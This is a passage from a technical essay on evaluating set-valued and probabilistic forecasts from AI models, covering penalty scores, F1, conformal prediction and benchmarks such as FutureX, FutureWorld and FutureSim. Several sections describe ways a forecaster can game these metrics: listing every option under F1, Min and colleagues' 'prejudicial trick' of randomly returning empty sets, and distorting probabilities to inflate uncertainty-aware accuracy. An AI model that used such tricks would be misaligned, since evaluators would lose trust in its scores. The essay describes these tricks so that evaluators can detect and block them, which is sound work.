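| {A, B} | 2 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 3.25 |
| {A, B, C} | 3 | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 3.50 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The loss is consistent with a one-line prompt directive: "List every outcome that you believe has a probability above 20%." This directive gives "plausible" the fixed meaning it lacked in the first section. It also lets a reader infer that the model assigns a probability of 20% or less to each outcome it left out.

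This is the warning rule from the first section, applied separately to each outcome. A false alarm adds a penalty of 1 and a miss adds a net penalty of 4 (5 minus the 1 avoided by leaving the outcome out), so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

Evaluators who prefer a score in which higher is better can give one point for a set that contains the truth and subtract λ for every outcome listed. The expected scores are then 0.30 for {A}, 0.35 for {A, B} and 0.30 for {A, B, C}, so the ranking is the same as before.

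When a score gives less credit for longer sets, the rule for choosing what to list is less simple. Heid, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction*, set out the general form of these scores, in which a correct set earns an amount that depends only on its size. For most sensible discounts, a program can find the best set by adding outcomes from most to least likely until the next one would lower the expected score. Whether an outcome belongs on the list then depends on the probabilities of the outcomes above it. Under the 0.65 version, for example, an outcome B with probability 0.25 stays off the list when A has 0.50, but would go on if A had 0.40. A reader who sees B on a list therefore can't tell what probability the model gave it.

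Even with a fixed price, the set doesn't show which of its members is the favorite. That requires probabilities for the listed outcomes.

The same threshold also has a role in conformal prediction, which chooses it from past results in order to reach a target coverage.

### F-measures and questions with several right answers

Search engines also return lists, which information retrieval researchers score with precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that are on the list. The F1 score combines them as twice the number of correct items listed, divided by the number of items listed plus the number of correct items that exist. If four options are correct and a model lists five options, three of them correct, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

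When only one outcome can be true, recall equals hit counting and precision equals discounted accuracy. F1 then gives a correct set of m outcomes a score of 2/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for a pair and 0.50 for a set of three. Corani and Antonucci point out that these scores always lie between those of the 0.65 and 0.80 versions. In the running example, {A} and {A, B} tie with an expected F1 of 0.50. Adding the next most likely outcome helps only if its probability is more than half the expected F1 of the set so far, so the threshold changes from question to question.

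F1 makes more sense when several options can be correct at once. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live benchmark that also serves as a training environment, gives the example "What will Google say during their next earnings call?" Any number of the 22 options, which include "Dividend", "TikTok" and "Gemini Live", could come true. An agent that lists ten of them is making ten claims, each of which can be wrong. An agent that lists ten candidates for one post is making a single claim, that the winner is among them. The first list is a detailed forecast and the second is a hedge, but a grading program receives both in the same form.

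*FutureX* (2025), another live benchmark, puts these two kinds of question in different levels. Level 1 has single-choice questions with few options, and Level 2 has questions with several answers, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). The benchmark was still issuing weekly questions in September 2026, when *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reported results on both levels. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) pools several models' answers to past FutureX questions, using a majority vote at Level 1. At Level 2 it treats each answer as a set and chooses the one with the highest average F1 against the other models' answers, so F1 gives partial credit only where several options can be right.

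*FutureX* uses a language model to add unrelated options to questions from prediction markets to make them harder. This complicates comparisons with chance. Suppose a question has four real candidates and six irrelevant ones. A random list of two has a 20% chance of containing the winner, but a model that only rules out the irrelevant names and picks two real ones at random has a 50% chance. The baseline should therefore count only the real candidates.

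*FutureWorld* uses F1 for both kinds of question. It tells agents that a multiple-choice question may have one or several correct options, even when the question is about a football match that can only end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Under F1, the less an agent knows about the match, the more it gains by listing every result. If it considers all three equally likely, its expected score is 0.33 for naming one, 0.44 for naming two and 0.50 for naming all three.

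FutureWorld's "simple multiple choice" questions have three or four options, so an agent that always lists all of them scores at least 40 out of 100, whatever the outcome. Over four days, six frontier agents averaged between 36.7 and 47.4 on these questions, so at least one of them would have done better by listing every option. The averages are noisy, because there are at most ten such questions a day. For yes-or-no questions, FutureWorld blocks this strategy by giving zero to any answer that names both options. Without that rule, naming both would always score 67.

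An evaluator can avoid the problem by marking in advance which questions have exactly one true outcome, then either asking for a single option on those questions or applying a fixed penalty for each option listed. The fixed penalty also works when several options can be true, if a penalty of 1/λ applies to each true option that the list misses. The rule for which options to list stays the same, even if the options are related, because listing an option with probability p still adds 1 to the expected loss and omitting it adds p/λ.

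### Setting the price from the user's costs

The right value of λ depends on what someone will do with the list. If the losses are known, λ is the loss from dealing with one listed outcome divided by the loss from missing the true one. Suppose an analyst spends an hour preparing for each candidate on the list, and eight hours catching up if the winner isn't on it. Then λ is 1/8, and the best answer in the running example is {A, B, C}, which takes an expected 3.8 hours. Both {A, B} and the full list would take an expected 4 hours.

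Many users can't put a number on their tolerance for imprecision. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) propose to find it by asking users for comparisons. They use the same family of curves as the 0.65 and 0.80 versions, controlled by one parameter, θ, which runs from 1 to 3. A pair that contains the true outcome earns (θ + 1)/4. That is 0.50 at θ = 1, which is discounted accuracy, 0.65 at θ = 1.6, 0.80 at θ = 2.2, and 1 at θ = 3, where the pair earns as much as a correct single answer.

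The procedure narrows down θ by repeated halving:

1. Take the midpoint of the remaining range. At the start this is θ = 2, where a correct pair earns 0.75.
2. Collect past examples on which a precise classifier and a more cautious one would have equal total scores at that midpoint. For instance, the precise one might be right on 80% of cases, while the cautious one gives a correct single answer on 65% and a correct pair on 20%. Both score 0.80, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80.
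3. Show the user the examples, with both classifiers' answers and the truth, and ask which classifier is preferable.
4. If the user prefers the cautious one, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half. Then repeat.

In tests on six data sets, each comparison needed 4 to 12 examples, and five rounds needed 32 to 42 in total. This seems manageable, but the users were simulated. Lopes de Souza and colleagues set θ to a value such as 1.4, checked that the procedure recovered it, and left trials with real people for later.

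Real users may be less consistent. The procedure shows them the true answers, and the flood and lava experiments in the previous section suggest that people value narrow forecasts beforehand but reward wide ones once they know the result. A user's choices could therefore overstate how much vagueness they would accept in a forecast they had to act on. An evaluator could test this by asking some users to compare the forecasts before seeing the true answers.

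The examples also need to include failures by both kinds of classifier, because a user who sees only cases where the precise classifier was right will always prefer it. Even then, some preferences are hard to predict. Lopes de Souza and colleagues note that when two sets both miss the truth, a user might prefer the larger one, because its size is a warning that the prediction is unreliable. The scores in this section don't account for that possibility, and a fixed penalty per outcome gives the larger set a worse score.

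### Empty sets and "don't know"

An empty set scores zero under discounted accuracy, F1 or any other score that only rewards correct sets, so naming something is never worse. With a fixed penalty for each candidate named, an empty set can be the best answer. Suppose ten candidates each have a 10% chance and λ is 0.2, so that each name adds 1 to the loss and a miss adds 5. Naming nobody gives a loss of 5, while naming one candidate gives an expected loss of 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5. The empty set then means that no candidate has more than a 20% chance.

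Zhang and Bates allow empty sets, but *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excludes them by definition. Either choice can work if the directive matches it. An evaluator who always wants at least one outcome can write: "List every outcome above 20%, or the single most likely one if there are none." The fixed penalty for each listed outcome is still consistent with this directive, because when no outcome is above 20%, listing only the most likely one gives the best expected score of any non-empty answer.

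If empty sets are allowed, they should get the full penalty of 5. Leaving them out of the average would let a model skip hard questions without penalty. The prompt should ask the model to write "none" when its set is empty, so that the grading program can tell a deliberate empty set from a failed response.

"Don't know" is a different answer, because a model might give it even when one outcome has a probability well above 20%. Corani and Antonucci describe a way to score it, called a reject option. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, a right answer gets none, and declining gets a fixed penalty d. The model should then decline whenever its most likely outcome has a probability below 1 − d. With d = 0.4, the model in the running example would decline, because A's probability of 0.50 is below 0.60.

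### When some errors cost more than others

So far, the penalty for missing an outcome has been the same for every outcome. If D would be a disaster, the evaluator can raise the penalty for missing it. Suppose the penalty is 20 for missing D and 5 for missing A, B or C, and each listed outcome still adds 1 to the loss. An outcome's threshold is the loss from listing it divided by the penalty for missing it, so D belongs on the list if its probability is above 5%, and the others if theirs are above 20%. The best answer in the example becomes {A, B, D}, with an expected loss of 3.75, compared with 4.75 for {A, B}. This answer omits C even though C is more likely than D, so the prompt has to state both thresholds. Otherwise a reader would think the model considered C less likely.

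Separate thresholds don't work if the penalty for a miss depends on what else is on the list. Tran and colleagues give the example of a drone that looks for leaf diseases on farms and calls in an expert when it finds one. If each expert covers all the diseases of one type of plant, a wrong diagnosis can still bring the right person. Listing a second disease of the same plant then adds little, while listing a disease of another plant may mean paying for a second visit.

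The evaluator can give the model a table of penalties and tell it to choose the set with the lowest expected penalty. But the table needs an entry for every combination of a possible set and a true outcome, so it quickly becomes too large. Four outcomes require 60 entries and ten require 10,230, even without the empty set. Tran and colleagues therefore use formulas that calculate the value of a set from the values of single answers, and choose them so that a program can find the best set without checking every one.

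## Building and judging prediction sets with conformal prediction

A fixed penalty for each listed outcome suits a user who knows how bad a miss would be. Many users would rather set a coverage target, such as having 90% of sets contain the true outcome. A model can use its own probabilities to build sets for that target, but if it is overconfident, the sets will be too small. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, uses the model's record on past questions to determine how much a new set must include.

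### From past questions to a new set

The usual version for language models is split conformal prediction. It sets aside some resolved questions (the calibration questions) that the model did not train on, and then takes four steps:

1. Choose a misfit score, which measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. (Researchers call it a nonconformity score.) A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the outcome. In the running example, where A has 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15 and D 0.10, the misfit scores are 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90.
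2. Calculate the misfit score of the outcome that actually happened in each of the n calibration questions. Suppose there are ten, and their scores in order are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.92.
3. Choose an allowed error rate, α, and take as the threshold the calibration score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 80% coverage, α is 0.20 and 11 × 0.80 is 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.80.
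4. For a new question, list every outcome whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold. Here that means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.20, so the set is {A, B}.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new question along with the n old ones. If the new question is like the old ones, its misfit score is equally likely to fall in any of 11 positions among the ten old scores, so it has a 9/11 (82%) chance of being no higher than the ninth. Taking 80% of ten instead would have made the eighth score, 0.70, the cutoff. The chance would then have been only 8/11 (73%), and the set would have been {A}.

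Higher coverage targets need more calibration questions. At 90%, the threshold is the tenth score, 0.92, and the set grows to all four outcomes. At 95%, the threshold would be the eleventh score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set is one that includes every outcome. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration questions, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The choice of misfit score affects the length of the sets. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the simple score above and a cumulative score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely outcome down to the one being scored. The cumulative score is 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.90 for C and 1.00 for D. The simple score produces shorter sets on average but may cover hard questions too rarely and easy ones too often. The cumulative score reduces that imbalance but makes the sets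 longer. If the model's probabilities are correct, no other score gives shorter sets on average than the simple one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) contains a proof that the most efficient method with valid coverage ranks outcomes by their true probability given the question.

### What the guarantee promises

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set for the next question has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the true outcome. This requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a model that guesses at random will need much larger sets to reach the same coverage.

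The probability in the guarantee is an average over questions. In the example, the model gives {A, B} a probability of 0.75, below the 80% target. These figures don't conflict, because other questions will have sets with a higher probability.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions, and an evaluator has only one set. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, gives a beta distribution for the coverage that a particular calibration set produces. With ten calibration questions and an 80% target, the true coverage has a 38% chance of being below 80%. With a 90% target, it will usually be between 84% and 95% with 100 calibration questions, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. The coverage observed in a test also varies with the test questions.

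The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of question separately. Suppose 80% of the questions are about sport and 20% about elections. A method that covers 98% of the sports results and 58% of the election results has 90% coverage overall. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every possible input only if its sets are uselessly large. An evaluator can still get a guarantee for each group by calibrating sport and elections separately, but each group then needs enough calibration questions.

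### Questions from a changing world

The order of forecasting questions matters because a threshold calibrated on earlier questions may give different coverage on later ones. A model's knowledge goes out of date as events move further from its training data. A crisis may follow quiet months, and a single election can settle dozens of questions at once. If a model gave the true outcome a probability below 0.20 in a fifth of last spring's questions but in two-fifths of this autumn's, a threshold of 0.20 calibrated in spring for 80% coverage will give 60% coverage in autumn.

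Coverage is one of the first figures a reader needs when judging forecasts, because a departure from the target may mean that the questions have changed. Boman argues that evaluators needn't report coverage, since any departure must come from chance or a programming error. That is reasonable for a fixed collection of images in random order.

Online variants of conformal prediction keep adjusting the threshold. In *Enhanced Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), the program changes the working error rate after each outcome. A hit raises it, which tends to shorten the next set, and a miss lowers it. With a 90% target and a basic step of 0.05, a hit would raise the error rate by 0.005 and a miss would lower it by 0.045, so one miss cancels nine hits. (Their rule also makes the steps smaller over time.)

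These methods aim for about 90% of the sets in a long sequence to contain the truth. They don't guarantee that coverage for the next question, and a later period of very large sets can offset a period of poor coverage. They also need prompt feedback, because if questions take six months to resolve, the threshold will reflect conditions from six months ago.

A method can meet its coverage target with very little forecasting ability. Hajihashemi and Shen tested their method on images from 20 classes, with distortions that changed over time. An existing method had 89.9% coverage with sets averaging 18.0 classes, and theirs had 89.2 to 89.8% with 17.9 to 18.0. A random list of 18 of the 20 classes has 90% coverage, so neither method did better than chance. On a harder test with 200 classes, the existing method's sets averaged 170.6 classes and had 89.6% coverage, about four points more than random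 lists of that size.

### How a worse method can produce shorter sets

Researchers usually compare conformal prediction methods by coverage and average set size, and prefer the method with the smallest sets among those that reach the target coverage. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how a method can do better on this comparison without forecasting any better.

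In one example, two doctors, Alice and Bob, estimate how long patients will take to recover. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three-quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Bob's ranges contain the true recovery time for 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, of patients, the same coverage as Alice's. His ranges average 0.75 × 5, or 3.75 years, which is shorter than her 4 years. But a quarter of his patients get a worthless answer, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

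The general version, which Min and colleagues call the "prejudicial trick", works with any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between the target coverage and 1, such as 0.96 for a 90% target.
2. For each question, return an empty set (or a single point, for numbers) with probability 1 − p.
3. Otherwise, use the ordinary method with a higher target of (1 − α)/p. In this case that is 0.90/0.96, or 93.75%.

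Overall coverage is then 0.96 × 93.75%, which is 90% again. Min and colleagues tried the trick on ten standard data sets with numerical outcomes, shifting the true values by 5 to 20 units to imitate a model with a systematic error. Coverage was between 89% and 91% throughout.

| Data set | Average length, ordinary method | Average length, with the trick | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS-19 (medical spending) | 42.34 | 41.92 | −1.0% |
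| MEPS-20 | 41.98 | 41.41 | −1.4% |
| MEPS-21 | 42.28 | 41.90 | −0.9% |
| Bike | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| Blog-data | 41.67 | 41.13 | −1.3% |
| Bio | 21.13 | 20.44 | −3.3% |
| Facebook-1 | 20.81 | 20.80 | 0.0% |
| Facebook-2 | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |
| Concrete | 10.32 | 9.87 | −4.4% |
| Star | 10.14 | 9.63 | −5.0% |

The gains are small, but a new method can win a comparison by a few percent. The trick also worked on sets of categories, cutting average set size by 2 to 4% with nine image classifiers that were again deliberately biased. It didn't depend on empty answers, since a version that returned very small ranges instead shortened the average range on all ten data sets.

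The trick shortens the average range when a longer range raises coverage by a larger proportion than it adds length. Bob's range is a quarter longer than Alice's but covers a third more patients (80% against 60%). When misfit scores follow a normal distribution, the trick makes the average range longer. Going from 90% to 93.75% coverage would lengthen each range by about 13%, while returning nothing 4% of the time would cut the average length by only 4%.

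Extra coverage that adds little length is often a sign that the ordinary method's range was badly placed. Suppose recoveries in Alice's records are spread evenly over the first four years, at 15% of patients a year. The fifth year then accounts for 20%, more than any other, but her range leaves it out. A range from 1⅓ to 5 years would also cover 60% of patients, and at 3.67 years long it would be shorter than Bob's average. Scoring each answer, for example with the fixed penalty per outcome, removes the incentive to randomize, because a random mixture of two answers can't have a better expected score than the better of the two.

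### Checking for the trick

Min and colleagues propose a check called interval stability. The evaluator runs the method several times on the same question with the same calibration data, calculates the variance of the set's size, and averages this over all questions. Alice's value is 0. Bob's is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5², or about 4.7. On the ten data sets the ordinary method always had a value of 0, and the trick had values from 0.58 to 1.26. (These published values are much smaller than Min and colleagues' formula implies for the lengths in the table. For the bike data it would give at least 15, so the two sets of results probably use different scales.)

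A high value doesn't prove that a method uses the trick. Min and colleagues also tested localized conformal prediction, a respectable method that widens the range where a second model expects larger errors. Retraining that second model changed the ranges, with stability values from 0.01 to 1.41. On two of the data sets, the method's value was higher than the trick's.

A value of zero proves even less, because every deterministic method scores zero. Bob would pass if he gave the worthless answer to every patient whose file number ends in 00 to 24, since each patient would get the same answer every time. A forecasting system could do the same with a number calculated from the question's text. Min and colleagues accept this and describe a zero as a pass on one specific test. The check also measures only the size of the set, so it would miss a method that answers {A, B} on one run and {C, D}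 on the next.

Coverage by group doesn't reveal the trick either. When Min and colleagues divided the bike data by month, the lowest monthly coverage rose from 82.6% with the ordinary method to 85.7% with the trick, because the longer ranges helped the badly covered months more than the empty ones hurt them. Coverage by set size is a better test, because Bob's "immediate" answers are almost never right, however he chooses which patients get them.

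### Sets built from sampled answers

The procedure above needs a probability for every outcome. If a model's developer doesn't reveal these, an evaluator can estimate them by asking the same multiple-choice question many times and counting the answers. Ye and colleagues asked one open model, Qwen-72B, each question 50 times. The resulting sets contained 2.43 options on average, compared with 2.33 when they used the model's own probabilities.

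Open-ended questions are harder because they come with no list of options. A system has to sample answers, group those that mean the same thing, and choose the set from the groups. "Biden", "Joe Biden" and "President Biden" are one forecast, and counting them as three would make the model look less certain than it is. But if a program merges "a cut of 0.25 points" with "a cut of 0.5 points", the set will look smaller and more successful than it should.

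The larger difficulty is that the right answer may not be among the samples, in which case no choice of threshold can put it in the set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn this into a minimum achievable risk level. It is the number of calibration questions for which every sample was wrong, divided by n + 1. If the samples contain no right answer for 30 of 100 calibration questions, the minimum is 30/101, or about 30%. A system that returned every sample would have about 70% coverage, and a 90% target would be out of reach. (The rule that sets the threshold adds one more error as a precaution, so the lowest error rate it can accept here is 31/101.)

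Li and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions, with five open models and 20 sampled answers per question. Coverage typically missed its target when the allowed error rate was below the minimum, and was close to the target or better when the rate was above it. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less. Merging near-identical answers made the prediction sets shorter.

They also conclude that sets "significantly" outperform single answers, because the 20 samples contained a correct answer more often than the model's top answer was correct. This comparison counts hits, and it doesn't show that anyone could pick the correct answer out of the 20.

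*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) measured how far coverage can fall below a 90% target. Azizi sampled 50 answers to each question, ten for each of five rewordings. The results are for one small open model, Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | Questions with a matching sample | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
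| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Azizi also tested two other small models. Coverage equaled the share of questions with a matching sample in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and it reached 90% in only two. Larger models helped a little, raising the share of questions with a matching sample from 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 66% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

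A small set in the table is evidence that the model can answer correctly only if coverage is near its target. On SimpleQA, the average set had fewer than two answers, but nearly two-thirds of the sets left out the correct answer. The 50 samples had often agreed on a wrong one.

All these experiments used questions whose answers were already known. The gap could be larger in forecasting, because a surprise appointment may go to someone the model never names.

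### A label for everything else

One way to restore the guarantee is to let the set include a label that stands for every answer the model didn't produce. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues call this label "Everything Else" in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. A set that contains this label and all the sampled answers always covers the correct answer, but they point out that such a set gives the user no useful information. Their method is therefore designed to use the label as rarely as the coverage target allows.

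To decide when the label is needed, Noorani and colleagues estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the right answer hasn't yet appeared. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples that occurred exactly once. If 4 of 20 samples occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next sample will be new is 20%. This estimate describes the model's next output, which may have little to do with the truth. If a model produces the same wrong answer 20 times, the estimated missing mass is zero. Noorani and colleagues correct for such mismatches by calibrating on questions with known answers, but the estimate remains a weak guide to which questions need the label.

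Across 29 combinations of model and question set, Azizi measured how well different signals identified questions where no sampled answer matched the correct one. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and a detector trained for the purpose had 0.78. He then added a label meaning "none of these" and counted it as correct whenever no sample matched. With the trained detector, coverage on this measure was 92%, but the label appeared on 46% of questions. With the Good–Turing estimate, coverage was 99% and the label appeared on 88%.

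Reporting only "92% coverage" would therefore omit that nearly half the sets contained the label, and that the right answer was missing in only 57% of those cases. Azizi recommends reporting ordinary coverage, coverage with the label, and how often the label appears.

### Can one number rank the models?

Ranking models on a leaderboard requires a single figure. Ye and colleagues proposed "uncertainty-aware accuracy", the accuracy of the model's top option divided by the average set size and multiplied by the square root of the number of options. *Beyond the Score* (2025), a study of automated essay marking, uses the same name for a different formula, accuracy multiplied by the square root of (number of classes ÷ average set size). Set size matters less in this version, because doubling it divides the result by about 1.41 instead of 2.

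The table applies both formulas to the reading-comprehension results that Ye and colleagues published for the five most accurate models of similar size. Each question had six options, and the target was 90% coverage.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Ye formula | Essay-study formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.5% | 95.2% | 1.74 | 128.8 | 169.9 |
| Yi-6B | 86.0% | 94.1% | 1.92 | 109.7 | 152.0 |
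| Gemma-7B | 85.3% | 94.2% | 1.88 | 111.1 | 152.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 83.9% | 94.0% | 2.15 | 95.6 | 140.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.9% | 92.9% | 1.75 | 114.7 | 151.7 |

Mistral-7B ranks fifth on accuracy, second under the first formula and fourth under the second. Neither formula is derived from a user's losses, so there is no reason to prefer one of these rankings. Mistral-7B also had the lowest coverage of the five models, which probably explains some of its advantage in set size. Despite the name, the scores are not percentages, since a perfect model with six options and one-item sets would score 245 under both formulas.

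The score is also easy to manipulate if the forecaster supplies its own sets, because the formula doesn't include coverage. In the running example, {A} scores 0.50 ÷ 1 × 2, or 1.00, and {A, B} scores 0.50. A model that gives {A} on half of such questions and an empty set on the other half has the same accuracy, which depends only on the top option, but its average set size is 0.5 and its score is 2.00. As the share of empty sets approaches 100%, the score grows without limit.

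Requiring 90% coverage prevents the crudest version of this, but not the prejudicial trick, which cut the average set size from 301.5 to 288.5 for one of the image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested. If the classifier's top choices stayed the same, its uncertainty-aware accuracy by Ye's formula would rise 4.5%.

Cheating is harder when the model reports only probabilities and the evaluator builds the sets. With the simple misfit score and many calibration questions, correct probabilities give both the highest accuracy and the shortest sets at the target coverage, so no other report can do better. But some distorted reports do equally well. Squaring each probability without rescaling, for example, keeps all outcomes in the same order and leaves the sets unchanged, so the formula can't detect poor calibration. With the cumulative score, honest probabilities don't always give the shortest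 sets, so distorting them could improve a model's result. Ye and colleagues averaged the results from both misfit scores. An evaluator who already has the probabilities would do better to score them directly with a strictly proper scoring rule.

### What to report

A report should give coverage overall and for each type of question, along with the number of questions behind each figure. The types need to be fixed in advance, and could be based on subject area, time until resolution or number of options. Coverage figures for small groups are imprecise. With 50 questions and a true coverage of 90%, the observed figure will often be off by four percentage points. Coverage by month is especially useful for forecasts, because a steady fall would show that the calibration questions no longer resemble the new ones.

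Comparing average set sizes means little unless the methods have the same coverage. In the 200-class test by Hajihashemi and Shen, one setting of the new method cut the average set from 170.6 classes to 165.3, but coverage also fell, from 89.6% to 87.5%. An evaluator can use separate questions to adjust each method's threshold until the methods have the same coverage, then compare set sizes on the test questions. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for programs that pick out the relevant parts of a document. At the same coverage, the paper's method kept less text than hand-written prompts on all seven tasks, up to about 50% less. Each task used 100 calibration documents, so coverage could differ from its target by several percentage points.

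A comparison at one coverage target can also be misleading, because one method may give smaller sets than another at 80% coverage but larger ones at 95%. Boman therefore averages set size over a range of error rates, from almost zero up to the model's own error rate (7% for a model with 93% accuracy). This works for comparing misfit scores on one model, but a comparison of several models should use the same range for all of them. Otherwise, the less accurate models will have an easier test.

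Set size also needs a chance baseline. With four real options, random sets must contain 3.6 options on average to reach 90% coverage. In Ye and colleagues' reading test, Falcon-7B's sets averaged exactly that size and its accuracy was 25%, so it was guessing.

A report should give the share of sets of each size next to the average size, and count empty sets, full sets and any "everything else" label separately. Two methods can both average two outcomes per set when one always lists two and the other alternates between none and four. The report should also give coverage for each set size. If one-item sets are right 40% of the time and four-item sets 98% of the time, a user who trusts the one-item sets will often be wrong, even if overall coverage is 90%.

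The evaluator should run the whole system, including the sampling of answers, several times on the same questions and report how often the sets change in content as well as in size. Some variation is normal for a language model, but if a question gets {A, B} on one run and {C} on the next, a single published run gives a poor idea of what a user would receive.

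## Scoring several named outcomes with probabilities

A model can name several possible outcomes and give each a probability, which the evaluator can score directly instead of building a prediction set. This suits open-ended questions such as "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?", which come without a list of candidates. But it creates problems that a fixed list avoids. The model may not name the correct answer, two of its answers may mean the same thing, and an answer may be so broad that it is hard to get wrong.

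### The FutureSim score

Goel and colleagues score a forecast as 1 − Σ(p − y)², where p is the probability the model reported for an outcome, and y is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the rest. The sum covers every outcome the model named, plus the true outcome if the model didn't name it. In that case p is 0 for the true outcome, which subtracts another 1 from the score.

A forecast scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the correct answer, 0 if it names no outcomes, and −1 if it puts all its probability on a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues call this a "Brier skill score". The name fits if the baseline is a forecast that names no outcomes, because its Brier score is always 1.

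Their worked example compares two invented forecasts for Super Bowl LX, which the Seattle Seahawks won in February 2026.

| Team | First forecast | Squared error | Second forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawks (won) | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.15 | 0.7225 |
| Chiefs | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| 49ers | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Bills | Not named | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Score | | 0.725 | | −0.075 |

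Hit counting would give both forecasts full credit because both include the Seahawks. Under this score, the second forecast does slightly worse than one that names nobody.

### Why honest probabilities do best

The proof that the score is strictly proper follows the one for the Brier score, with an extra case for outcomes the model didn't name. If a named outcome with reported probability p\* happens, the score is 2p\* − Σp², where all sums are over the named outcomes. If something else happens, the score is −Σp². The expected score under the model's beliefs q is Σq² − Σ(p − q)², which is highest when every p equals the corresponding q.

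An honest model's expected score is therefore Σq², so each outcome it names adds the square of its probability, and unlikely outcomes add very little. In the running example (A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.10), naming only A gives an expected score of 0.25. Adding B raises it to 0.3125, adding C to 0.335 and adding D to 0.345.

This also shows how much a cap on list length can lower the expected score. Goel and colleagues allow five outcomes per question, to limit the number of answers they have to check. A model that gives probability to more than five outcomes should name the five most likely. The cap then lowers its expected score by at most 0.05, which happens when ten outcomes are equally likely. A cap of k outcomes lowers the expected score by at most 1/(4k), which is 0.25 for a cap of one.

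The proof assumes that the named outcomes are distinct, which fails if the model repeats an answer. It also assumes that each named outcome matches at most one of the outcomes in the model's underlying probability distribution, which fails if an answer is broad enough to match several.

### What the benchmark found

Goel and colleagues tested five models that were current in spring 2026 on a replay of January to March 2026. Each agent began on a simulated 24 December 2025, could search only news published up to the simulated date, and could revise its forecasts every day. The 330 questions came from Al Jazeera articles and resolved between 1 January and 28 March. The researchers removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026.

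The best agent, GPT 5.5, gave its highest probability to the correct outcome on only 25% of the remaining questions. Goel and colleagues found that none of the top four models had the right top answer on 229 questions, and all four had it on only 33. The models with downloadable weights had negative average scores in their standard setups, so they would have done better by naming no outcomes. Their averages rose above zero in a modified setup that added memory tools and forecasting guidelines.

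An agent with some knowledge can still score below zero. Suppose it names one outcome per question, is right a quarter of the time, and always states the same probability, c. Its average score is 0.5c − c², which is 0.0625 if it states 25%, zero if it states 50%, and negative above that. The break-even probability is always twice the agent's accuracy.

Among GPT 5.5's wrong final predictions, 27.4% gave the top answer a probability of at least 0.50, and 9.1% gave it at least 0.75. That is more confident errors than a calibrated forecaster would make, even though such a forecaster is wrong a quarter of the time when it says 75%. GPT 5.5's accuracy of 25% means about 82 right answers and 248 wrong ones. Roughly 23 of the wrong ones had a probability of at least 0.75, and another 45 had between 0.50 and 0.75. A calibrated forecaster should have at least three right answers for each error in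 the first group and at least one for each error in the second, or about 114 in total, but GPT 5.5 had only 82 across all levels of confidence.

Better accuracy didn't always improve the score. When Goel and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 each question separately, one day before it resolved, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%, but the Brier skill score hardly changed. They attribute this to how the model divided probability among its answers. When they gave the agent no news from after the first day, accuracy fell to 17.9% and the score ended below zero, because the agent kept raising its confidence without new evidence.

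### One guess and its probability

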